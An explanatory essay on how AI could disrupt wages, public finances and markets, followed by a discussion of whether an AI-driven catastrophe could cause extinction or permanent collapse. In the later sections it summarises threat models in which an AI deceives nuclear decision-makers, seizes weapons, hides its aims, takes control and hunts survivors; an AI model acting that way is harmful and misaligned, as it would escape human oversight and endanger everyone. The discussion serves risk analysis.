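AI could disrupt an economy long before it replaced most human work. Workers could lose jobs or pay, and governments could lose the taxes on that pay. Investors have also put enormous sums into AI and could lose much of the money if it earns less than they expect. Job losses are most likely if AI works very well and a financial crash if it disappoints, but both could happen at once if AI systems were good enough to replace workers and so cheap that the companies selling them made little profit.

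### How automation affects wages

Economists often study automation by dividing jobs into tasks, an approach that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. An accountant, for example, collects receipts, enters figures, looks for errors and advises clients. If software takes over the data entry, each set of accounts takes the accountant fewer hours, which reduces the demand for accountants. But accounts also become cheaper, so more businesses may buy them, and the accountant has more time to give advice. New tasks also appear, such as checking the software's work. Accountants' pay rises or falls depending on whether these effects outweigh the loss of data entry work.

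Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply this idea to a whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As technology improves, machines become able to do harder and harder tasks, and only people can do the rest. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for another. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

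*Y* = *A* / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*]

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the stock of capital, such as machines and computers, *L* is the amount of labour, and *A* is the general level of technology. The formula applies when labour is scarce compared with capital. The wage is the output that one more unit of labour would add.

At the start of the simulations, machines can do about 61% of tasks, and workers receive 66% of output. If the machines' share of tasks jumps to 70% while the stock of capital stays the same, the formula gives 19% more output but 17% lower wages, because the same number of people are competing to do fewer tasks. If the stock of capital also grew by about 20%, wages would return to their starting level, since extra machines make the remaining human work more valuable. If machines could do 82% of tasks and the stock of capital had not grown, output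 would be 31% higher than at the start and wages 64% lower.

Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In one version of the model, harder tasks always remain for people. If technology automates 1% of those remaining tasks each year, wages eventually grow by 2% a year. Wages grow faster as the automation rate rises to 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, investment starts to fall behind and wages grow more slowly. Above 18%, wages collapse until a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. These thresholds depend on assumptions about saving and technology, so they are not forecasts.

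Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks become automatable each year, without end | They rise roughly in line with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
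| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover in about year 9 |

Output grows very fast in both AGI scenarios, eventually by 18% a year in the baseline one, so a shortage of goods does not cause the collapse in wages. The model's typical household both works and owns capital, so its gains from the machines would make up for its lost pay, but most real households own little and live mainly on wages. The model also assumes that everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. In practice, employers seldom cut pay sharply, so some people would probably end up unemployed rather than on lower pay.

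New kinds of work have often replaced old ones, which is a good reason to doubt that human labour will lose its value. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, still has to define a goal, read the result and judge it. If machines can do each of those things, they can do the new job too. People might choose to keep some work human, such as the work of priests and judges, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. Scarce land or minerals would instead hold wages back. When they add a scarce resource to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years. Nobody has measured how difficult the hardest human tasks are for machines, so the model cannot be used to tell which scenario is most likely.

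### What happened to jobs in 2026

The American labour market showed no sign of collapse by the end of 2026. Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and 178,000 people had left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hourly pay had risen 3% in a year, while prices had risen nearly 4%. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) adds that 28% of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, which the jobs site Indeed called the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

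AI is only one possible cause of this mixture. Baby boomers are retiring, immigration has fallen and borrowing has become more expensive. AI is also creating jobs for the people who build its infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on data centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the level a year earlier. Factories added 101,000 jobs and construction companies 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, after both cut jobs in 2025. Many of these jobs will last only as long as companies keep building.

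Most firms have had little time to reorganise around AI. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it, according to Employ America. By the summer of 2026 the share was about 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. The Census Bureau changed its question between 2023 and 2026, so part of the increase comes from that change. More than three-quarters of firms still did not report using AI, and effects on employment may take years to appear.

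The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help to do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the least exposed. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

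Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms grew by about 6%. The gap among young workers came mainly from employers hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them work. The task-based account predicts this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar split among freelancers after ChatGPT's release: demand for writing and translation fell, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

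Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap between the occupations. Some of the gap began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for workers' education. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which contain few very small firms, than in national surveys.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers another explanation. Remote work makes it harder for beginners to learn from colleagues and for managers to supervise them, so employers may prefer experienced staff. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do remotely, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Researchers who look only at AI could therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

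To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. When they considered the two separately, high exposure to each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

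The timing supports them too. The junior share of hires was already about five points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released, according to the essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the decline to about six months before the release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also tested whether remote work explained their gap, partly with Lambert and Schindler's data, and the gap persisted. Their paper measures how many young people have jobs in an occupation, whereas Lambert and Schindler's measures the junior share of new hires. The gap in the payroll data kept widening until June 2026, but Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring. It is less clear why it would still be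 widening the gap four years later, and AI may account for some of that growth. Lambert and Schindler say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI.

Graduate unemployment doesn't show whether AI is causing job losses either. If AI were mainly replacing office workers, unemployment should have risen more among graduates than among others, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that it had risen among young people both with and without degrees. Recent graduates' job prospects had also been getting worse for years before firms adopted AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that unemployment among graduates from occupations more exposed to AI had risen by 0.55 percentage points, even though the number of graduates working in those occupations had grown. This suggests that unemployment rose because more people were moving in and out of those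 jobs, not because the jobs were disappearing.

In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) likewise sees "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Kristalina Georgieva heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises governments and lends to those in financial trouble. She writes that about 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% in rich countries, are exposed to AI. A job is exposed if AI could change some of its tasks, so these figures do not predict how many people will lose their jobs.

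### What lower wages would do to public finances

Georgieva called AI "a slow-moving tsunami" at the IMF's annual meeting in October 2026. The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reports that she was worried about income moving from workers to the owners of capital. Many governments tax work more heavily than capital, so this shift could reduce their revenue even if the economy grew.

In a hypothetical country with an annual output of 100, workers receive 60 as wages and owners receive 40 as income from capital. The government taxes wages at 30%, raising 18, and capital income at 15%, raising 6. Other taxes raise 12, so total revenue is 36, half of it from labour. If total wages fall by 20%, from 60 to 48, labour taxes fall from 18 to 14.4. Total revenue then drops by a tenth, to 32.4, unless other taxes make up the gap.

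The effect on tax revenue depends on who receives the money that used to be paid as wages. If output stays at 100 and the 12 in lost wages becomes profit inside the country, the government collects an extra 1.8 from capital, which fills half the gap. It could fill the rest by raising its tax on capital income from 15% to about 18.5%. If AI also increased output to 112 and all of the increase went to capital, the government would not need to raise any tax. But if the profits went to AI companies abroad, it would have to raise the capital tax to 24% to fill the gap. Countries that use a lot of AI but own little of it are therefore most at risk.

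Matters would be worse than in the illustration, because it leaves out the fall in sales tax revenue when people with lower wages buy less, and the extra support that people without jobs would need. Governments usually borrow to get through such a period, but many have already borrowed heavily. Public debt is close to 100% of the world's annual output, according to The Daily Upside's *IMF Warns of AI ‘Tsunami’ That Will Wash Away Jobs, Tax Revenue*. At that level, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs governments about 1% of output a year.

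### What would happen if AI investment disappointed

The same newsletter reports a forecast by the research company Gartner that worldwide spending on AI would rise by 49% in 2026, to $2.7 trillion, or roughly 2% of world output. Companies are spending this money before they know how much customers will pay. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* says that the IMF, in its October 2026 report on financial stability, saw "growing evidence" that AI might need less investment than companies had planned or bring smaller gains. Cheaper AI could therefore cause a crash even if the technology kept improving.

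The spread of the damage would depend largely on debt. When share prices fall, shareholders lose money but companies don't have to repay them, whereas loans must still be repaid in full. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with their own capital rather than loans, so a fall in prices would not necessarily spread to the financial system. Realtid's *IMF* contrasts this with the fund's view a year later, when the largest cloud companies accounted for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of company debt, up from less than 1% in 2024.

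Some of the money that companies invest in AI developers also comes back to them as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to buy $40 billion of computing from it. The cloud company counts on that revenue when it borrows to build data centres. If the developer's sales are too low for it to keep its promise, the cloud company loses its investment and the expected revenue but still owes the debt. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

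Investors have borrowed to buy shares too. A fund that buys shares with $100 million of its own money and $200 million it has borrowed loses $60 million if prices fall by 20%. Its lenders may then demand more collateral, and the fund has to sell shares to provide it, which pushes prices down further. The IMF cites the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had to sell assets in July 2026 after losses on large, concentrated bets on AI.

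Two earlier crashes show how much debt matters. The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, lost almost 80% of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the recession was mild and unemployment peaked at 6.3%. In the crisis of 2008, the losses fell on banks and indebted households, and unemployment reached 10%. In 2025 the AI boom looked more like the first case, but it has since moved towards the second. Vamvakidis and Wu still judge the world's banks resilient overall. But in the IMF's test of a severe downturn, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier.

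A crash would destroy the value of investments in data centres but leave the buildings and the knowledge of how to use them. Telephone companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and their successors later used it cheaply. AI chips would lose value faster than cable because better ones soon replace them. AI developers would have less money to train new models. That might leave more time to make models safe, although a company struggling to survive might cut its safety work first.

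### How governments could cushion the losses

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a worse-paid job. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade and whose new jobs paid less than $50,000. The scheme covered half the difference in pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the scheme appears to have paid for itself. A randomised trial of a similar payment in Canada in the 1990s found only a small effect. Wage insurance also only helps people who can find another job, so it suits gradual change better than a collapse in wages across the economy.

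Benefits that start automatically avoid legislative delays. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Poverty in the United States, measured after taxes and benefits, fell from about 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020 despite enormous job losses. But the extra payments expired at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, because Congress had not agreed to extend them. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed sending people money whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year.

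A trigger of this kind might miss the changes AI brings. In November 2026 unemployment fell while employers were cutting jobs, because people had left the workforce. If AI leads firms to stop hiring beginners, those affected will often be people who have never had a job, who usually do not qualify for unemployment benefits in the United States. Governments could instead link support to the share of young people in work. Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, wants permanent payments to employers that hire graduates and other beginners, like the temporary ones governments made in past crises (The Daily Upside).

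Taxing capital more would recover revenue from whoever gained from automation, and the United States has room to do so. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US tax system took at least 25% of the return to labour but only about 5% of the return to equipment and software, a gap that encourages companies to automate even where machines are no better than people. But companies can move profits abroad. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but they have carried out the agreement slowly and unevenly. Korinek and Suh's model also suggests that investment holds wages up while people still have tasks to do, so a tax that discouraged investment would reduce pay. This objection would no longer apply after full automation, because wages would no longer depend on investment.

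A public investment fund would give citizens a share of the profits without a new tax on those profits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part-time. A fund would have to be very large to replace lost tax revenue. The invented country above lost revenue worth 3.6% of its output, so a fund that could safely pay out 3% of its value each year would have to be worth 120% of annual output. Norway's fund is worth more than that, but it took three decades to build from oil. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would gain value when they profited from replacing workers, which is when citizens would need it, but it would lose value in an AI crash.

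Basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without conditions. Recipients worked slightly more than the comparison group and reported better wellbeing. An American trial, partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. Neither trial is evidence that a basic income would make large numbers of people stop working.

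But both trials took place in ordinary economies and paid a small number of people with money from elsewhere, so they cannot show how prices, wages or politics would change if everyone received the payment and many had no other income. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects. As wages shrank, people would need the payment more, but taxes on work would raise less money to fund it. The payment would also create the one-sided dependence on the state that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

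### How an economic crisis could make other disasters worse

During the Great Depression, American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and about one worker in four was unemployed. By 1937 output was above its 1929 level. The farms, factories and skills had survived, so people could use them again once demand and credit returned. A wage collapse caused by AI would leave even more productive capacity in place. It could still cause great suffering if people had no income to buy what the machines made, but governments could relieve that by redistributing the proceeds. The damage would become existential only if something else made it permanent, such as a regime that nobody could remove or another disaster that the weakened state failed to contain.

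The Depression also shows the political danger Ord had in mind when he called mass unemployment a risk factor. In Germany, the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, when millions were out of work. Hardship helped bring to power a government that started a world war, though it did not make that outcome inevitable, since the United States, Britain and Sweden remained democracies.

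A state short of money also has fewer ways to protect people. After Greece's debt crisis began, the government cut its health budget deeply. Alexander Kentikelenis and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2014 that new HIV infections among people who inject drugs had risen from 15 in 2009 to 484 in 2012, while programmes that handed out clean needles were losing funds. Those programmes had been small even before the crisis, so the cuts were not the only cause. Infections fell once health workers expanded testing and treatment, but the delay had let a preventable outbreak grow.

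Higher interest rates could make it harder for governments to respond to a new pandemic as they did in 2020. The United States approved about $4.6 trillion in relief during COVID-19, and for most of the first year it could borrow for ten years at less than 1%. Borrowing that sum at 1% costs $46 billion a year in interest. At the 5% that investors were demanding in December 2026, it would cost $230 billion. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that governments now have much less room to support their economies after a shock than in the past.

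Several shocks might also arrive together. The IMF's stability report named an AI crash, a jump in the cost of government borrowing and a major cyberattack as plausible triggers of a crisis, and Vamvakidis told reporters that each might be manageable alone. A cyberattack that stopped payments for two days would be a nuisance in a calm year, but during a market crash, people who could not reach their savings might assume their bank had failed and try to withdraw everything when it reopened. The government would then have to rescue sound banks as well as weak ones, with money it might also need to repair the damaged systems.

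## Could a catastrophe kill everyone?

Attacks, blackouts and economic crises could together kill billions of people, but humanity goes extinct only if nobody survives. A disease that infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. People who discuss AI often overlook this difference between mass death and extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation.

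ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. History is therefore a poor guide to how likely extinction is. Researchers can still examine what would have to happen for the last survivors to die, and whether AI could cause that.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues examined whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by examining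 nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* describes three ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war: a government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. But Vermeer and his colleagues expected some people to survive even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone directly or contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

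The comparison with the asteroid offers little reassurance by itself, since that impact wiped out almost every large land animal. Better evidence comes from climate models, which suggest that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia might cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern by 5 to 10°C, where farming could probably continue in places such as New Zealand and Australia. The conclusion applies only to today's arsenals. In the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads, and a future arms race could produce more.

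Vermeer's team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A single disease would probably leave survivors, but they thought a combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they learned of the danger, because AI would have to kill them some other way. AI would also need capable robots or human helpers for the physical work. That goes far beyond the help with laboratory knowledge that current models provide. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

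The report's team thinks ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team calls this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, but says AI's role in it is unclear.

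Anyone who attempted this would find it hard to keep it secret. In 2018 scientists reported that routine air measurements showed someone was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a gas that governments had agreed to stop producing. The releases fell sharply after the report. Heating the whole planet beyond survival would take more than 10,000 times as much gas. But the CFC-11 releases had been rising since about 2012, so it took several years to expose them. If someone stored the gases and released them all at once, air measurements would show nothing until it was too late, although the factories and storage tanks would be hard to hide.

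The team concluded that none of the three methods would cause extinction by accident. To kill everyone, an AI system would need to have extinction as an objective and to control important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep working after the people who maintained it had died, because it would still have to kill those who survived society's collapse. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

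An AI system's need to survive without people is a strong constraint at present. According to The Sociable, the report says that the infrastructure AI runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people were dead, so a system that attacked too early would shut down before it reached the last survivors. Robots could change this, and RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of them might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. But to last for decades by itself, an AI system would need to mine copper, repair power grids and make new chips, and robots that can attack people cannot necessarily do all of that.

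Vermeer does not think the danger justifies halting AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He prefers measures that would help whatever the threat, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. Those measures are easy to support, but his team's work does not settle whether a halt would be worthwhile, because that depends partly on the probability of extinction, which they did not estimate.

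### Whether a superintelligence would need these methods

The following month, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, published a rebuttal called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that nothing would restrict an advanced AI to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. Vermeer and his colleagues were trying to predict the behaviour of something much cleverer than themselves, which might find a method no human has considered.

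Its other objection is that an AI system might take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country to gain control of it. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI system might likewise take control by killing relatively few people, or by manipulating and hiring people, and then have as long as it wanted to cause extinction by any means.

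The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The Dutch surrendered partly because of the bombing, but also because German troops had already overrun much of the country and could occupy the rest. The occupation also ended after five years, because outside armies defeated Germany. After a worldwide takeover there would be no outside army, which strengthens the Observatory's case.

Some readers of the rebuttal wanted a concrete example. One argued that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that critics of the RAND study should start by describing a strategy it had missed. This reader also could not see how a loss of control would make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The reply was that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry.

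Asking for a credible alternative method is reasonable, because otherwise no evidence could count against the claim that a superintelligence would find one. Defenders of the claim sometimes answer that a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. That comparison is limited because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times under fixed rules, while nobody has watched people compete with a superintelligence. Since an unknown method is possible, the RAND study should not be treated as proof of safety, but that possibility is little help in estimating the danger.

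The argument about control is more useful because it does not rely on an unknown weapon. If an AI system ran the world's factories and governments, it would have no inspectors to deceive, and it could look for isolated communities one at a time over many years. Most of the obstacles Vermeer's team identified depend on people still being able to resist. Whether extinction is feasible therefore depends heavily on whether an AI system could take over, and the evidence that it could is mostly extrapolation. A takeover would give the system the means to kill everyone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

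### Extinction as a side effect

AI systems that had taken control might kill people without intending to. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing forests and draining wetlands for farms, and hardly any of those farmers intended this. Christiano similarly says that people might die after a takeover because the environment had become uninhabitable. This could happen without the first of RAND's four conditions, having extinction as an objective, as long as the AI systems no longer depended on people and did not care whether the Earth remained habitable for humans.

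Waste heat from machines could kill everyone. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, and almost all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. If machines used a hundred times as much, and generated it in nuclear reactors, they would add about 4 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use growing by 10% a year would reach that level in less than 50 years. After another 24 years of the same growth, it would add ten times as much heat, and few places, if any, would remain habitable.

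That much growth is far from certain. Machines also work less well in great heat, so an AI system might limit its energy use or move its industry into space for its own sake. It might also leave people somewhere to live if it cared about them even slightly, but whether it would care depends on what its training had led it to value.

A takeover might instead leave the natural environment intact but stop the services people rely on. If AI systems ran the farms, power stations and waterworks and then used them for something else, billions of people could starve, though it is much less clear that everyone would.

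### Whether the survivors of a collapse would die out

Few people have studied what would happen to survivors if the whole world lost its food, water and power systems. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on this than anyone else. In her 2020 analysis, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?*, Rodriguez assumes that an initial disaster has killed a given share of humanity and asks whether the survivors would die out within about a generation.

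| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a severe change in climate, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She calls extinction "fairly likely" in the third case in one sentence of her post, but this is evidently a slip, because her summary and final judgement both have "fairly unlikely".

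Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because so few people would have to survive. She puts the number needed to avoid serious inbreeding at 100 to 1,000, while Vermeer puts it at a few thousand. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them could keep farming without modern supplies. Others would have what she calls a grace period, when they could live on food left in shops and warehouses while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. If only 800,000 people were left, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last them 50 years, though much of the food would spoil long before then.

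Rodriguez takes seriously the evidence that this learning is hard. When the Franklin expedition became stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s, more than 100 well-equipped men died in a region where Inuit hunters had lived for generations. The explorers did not know local techniques, such as finding the holes in the ice where seals come up to breathe. She replies that survivors today would have books, and she found nearly all the missing information in a popular survival guide. Reading about a technique doesn't guarantee being able to use it, but only a small fraction of the survivors would have to succeed.

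If 800,000 survivors were scattered over the world, some groups might be too small to last alone. If they lived in bands of ten, each band would on average have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. They could make this easier by lighting fires on high ground or repairing old radios. Rodriguez is less sure what would happen if fear of disease made the bands avoid one another for decades. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

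These are rough judgements. Rodriguez spent about an hour on some parts of the analysis, including the effect of natural disasters on the smallest population, and she calls her work a first step. One reader thought that even her second case was too pessimistic, since 800 million is about as many people as were alive in 1750, and farmers now know how to grow far more on the same land. Another was more pessimistic than she was, and expected survivors to live by scavenging, fight over leftover weapons and so learn few useful skills. Rodriguez also left out any second catastrophe, although the RAND report warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

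### Why many groups may not be much safer than one

Rodriguez supports her judgement of the third case with a calculation. Suppose that the 800,000 survivors form 80 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is

0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,600, which she rounds to 1 in 5,000. Very bad odds for each group therefore turn into very good odds for humanity. The result is sensitive to her assumptions, though. If each group's chance of dying out is 99%, the probability of extinction rises to 45%. If the survivors instead form eight groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance of dying out, it is about 17%.

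The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a pathogen that reaches all of them. Otherwise, each group still has a 90% chance of dying out by itself. The probability of extinction is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.1002

or slightly over 10%, which is about 460 times as high as before. Adding more groups would hardly help. With a million of them, the probability would still be 10%, because the shared cause would kill them all together.

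A shared cause can make it much more likely that every group dies out, even if it isn't certain to kill any of them. Suppose the climate after the disaster is equally likely to be harsh or mild, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out in a harsh climate and an 81% chance in a mild one. Each group's overall chance of dying out is still 90%, as in the original example, but the probability that all 80 die out is now about 22%, almost all of it from the harsh climate.

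Rodriguez acknowledges that any link between the groups makes her figures too low. Her examples are a nuclear winter, which would affect everyone to some extent, and shock and distrust, which might make survivors everywhere less willing to cooperate. She still considers independence a fairly safe assumption in her third case, because the groups would live far apart and seldom travel. This is reasonable for most natural dangers, since a drought in Australia does not cause a flood in Peru, and a contaminated well harms only the people who drink from it.

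An intelligent adversary would make a shared fatal cause much more plausible, because its ability to find and kill people would threaten all 80 groups. Unlike a storm, it could search for survivors, learn from each failure and reuse what worked against one group on the next. It could also combine methods, using one to reach people who were safe from another. Distance would protect people only while it kept them hidden, and the fires and radio signals that might help small bands find one another would also reveal where they were.

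The adversary could be human. One reader of Rodriguez's post expects the risk of extinction from war to come mainly from future arsenals far larger than today's, including millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones that hunt survivors, even in bunkers. People who released such weapons would probably be trying to win a war, not end humanity, but the drones might keep following their instructions after everyone who could recall them was dead. The drones would still need power and repairs, so to kill everyone they would have to find the last survivors before breaking down.

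A hostile AI system with its own factories would not face that limit, but it might have little reason to hunt everyone down. A few thousand foragers on remote islands could not threaten a system that controlled the rest of the world. An AI whose only goal was power could ignore them, leaving humanity permanently disempowered rather than extinct. The foragers could also survive if the AI let farms and power stations fail, since they would not depend on them. But they would die if the AI's industry made the whole planet too hot to live on.

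## Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

If some people survived a catastrophe, their descendants might rebuild an industrial civilisation, or they might live as farmers or foragers until a natural disaster wiped them out. Only the second outcome would be an existential catastrophe. In 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez followed her study of the survivors' first decades with a draft about the centuries after that. She later posted it on the EA Forum, and now warns that parts of it are probably wrong. She now thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for a very long time. She also did research for *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill is similarly optimistic about recovery.

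### What survivors would need

People can work as smiths, doctors or teachers only if farmers grow more than they eat. Rodriguez, who relies heavily on Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, thinks survivors could grow this surplus with simple methods. Manure supplies nitrogen, wood ash supplies potassium and crushed bones supply phosphorus. Using these fertilisers, crop rotation and basic tools, one farm worker could support five other people, about as many as after Britain's agricultural revolution. Survivors who had lost their crops could look for seeds in vaults, though the best-known one is on an Arctic island.

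A few hundred people might be enough for humanity to survive, but an industrial economy requires far more. A population of 10,000 that grew by 1% a year would take about 650 years to reach seven million, roughly the population of Britain when it began to industrialise, and Britain also traded with much of the world.

Knowledge would probably survive in some form. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. But people have lost useful skills even with examples in front of them. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete for well over a thousand years while the Pantheon stood in Rome. Small groups are especially likely to lose skills, because most learners end up worse than their teachers and a small group has few who do better. Books would help prevent this.

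Tools are a more hopeful case. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Precise metal screws took two or three centuries to develop, but survivors could copy ones they found in abandoned factories.

Energy may be the hardest requirement. Britain industrialised with coal, and people have dug up much of the coal that was easy to reach. Rodriguez thinks enough remains, because in 2018 a single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as Britain did in 1850. But the mine relies on huge machines and long railways that survivors would not have, and few of them would live near it. Survivors could burn charcoal instead, as some Brazilian ironworks still do, if they could spare the land to grow the wood.

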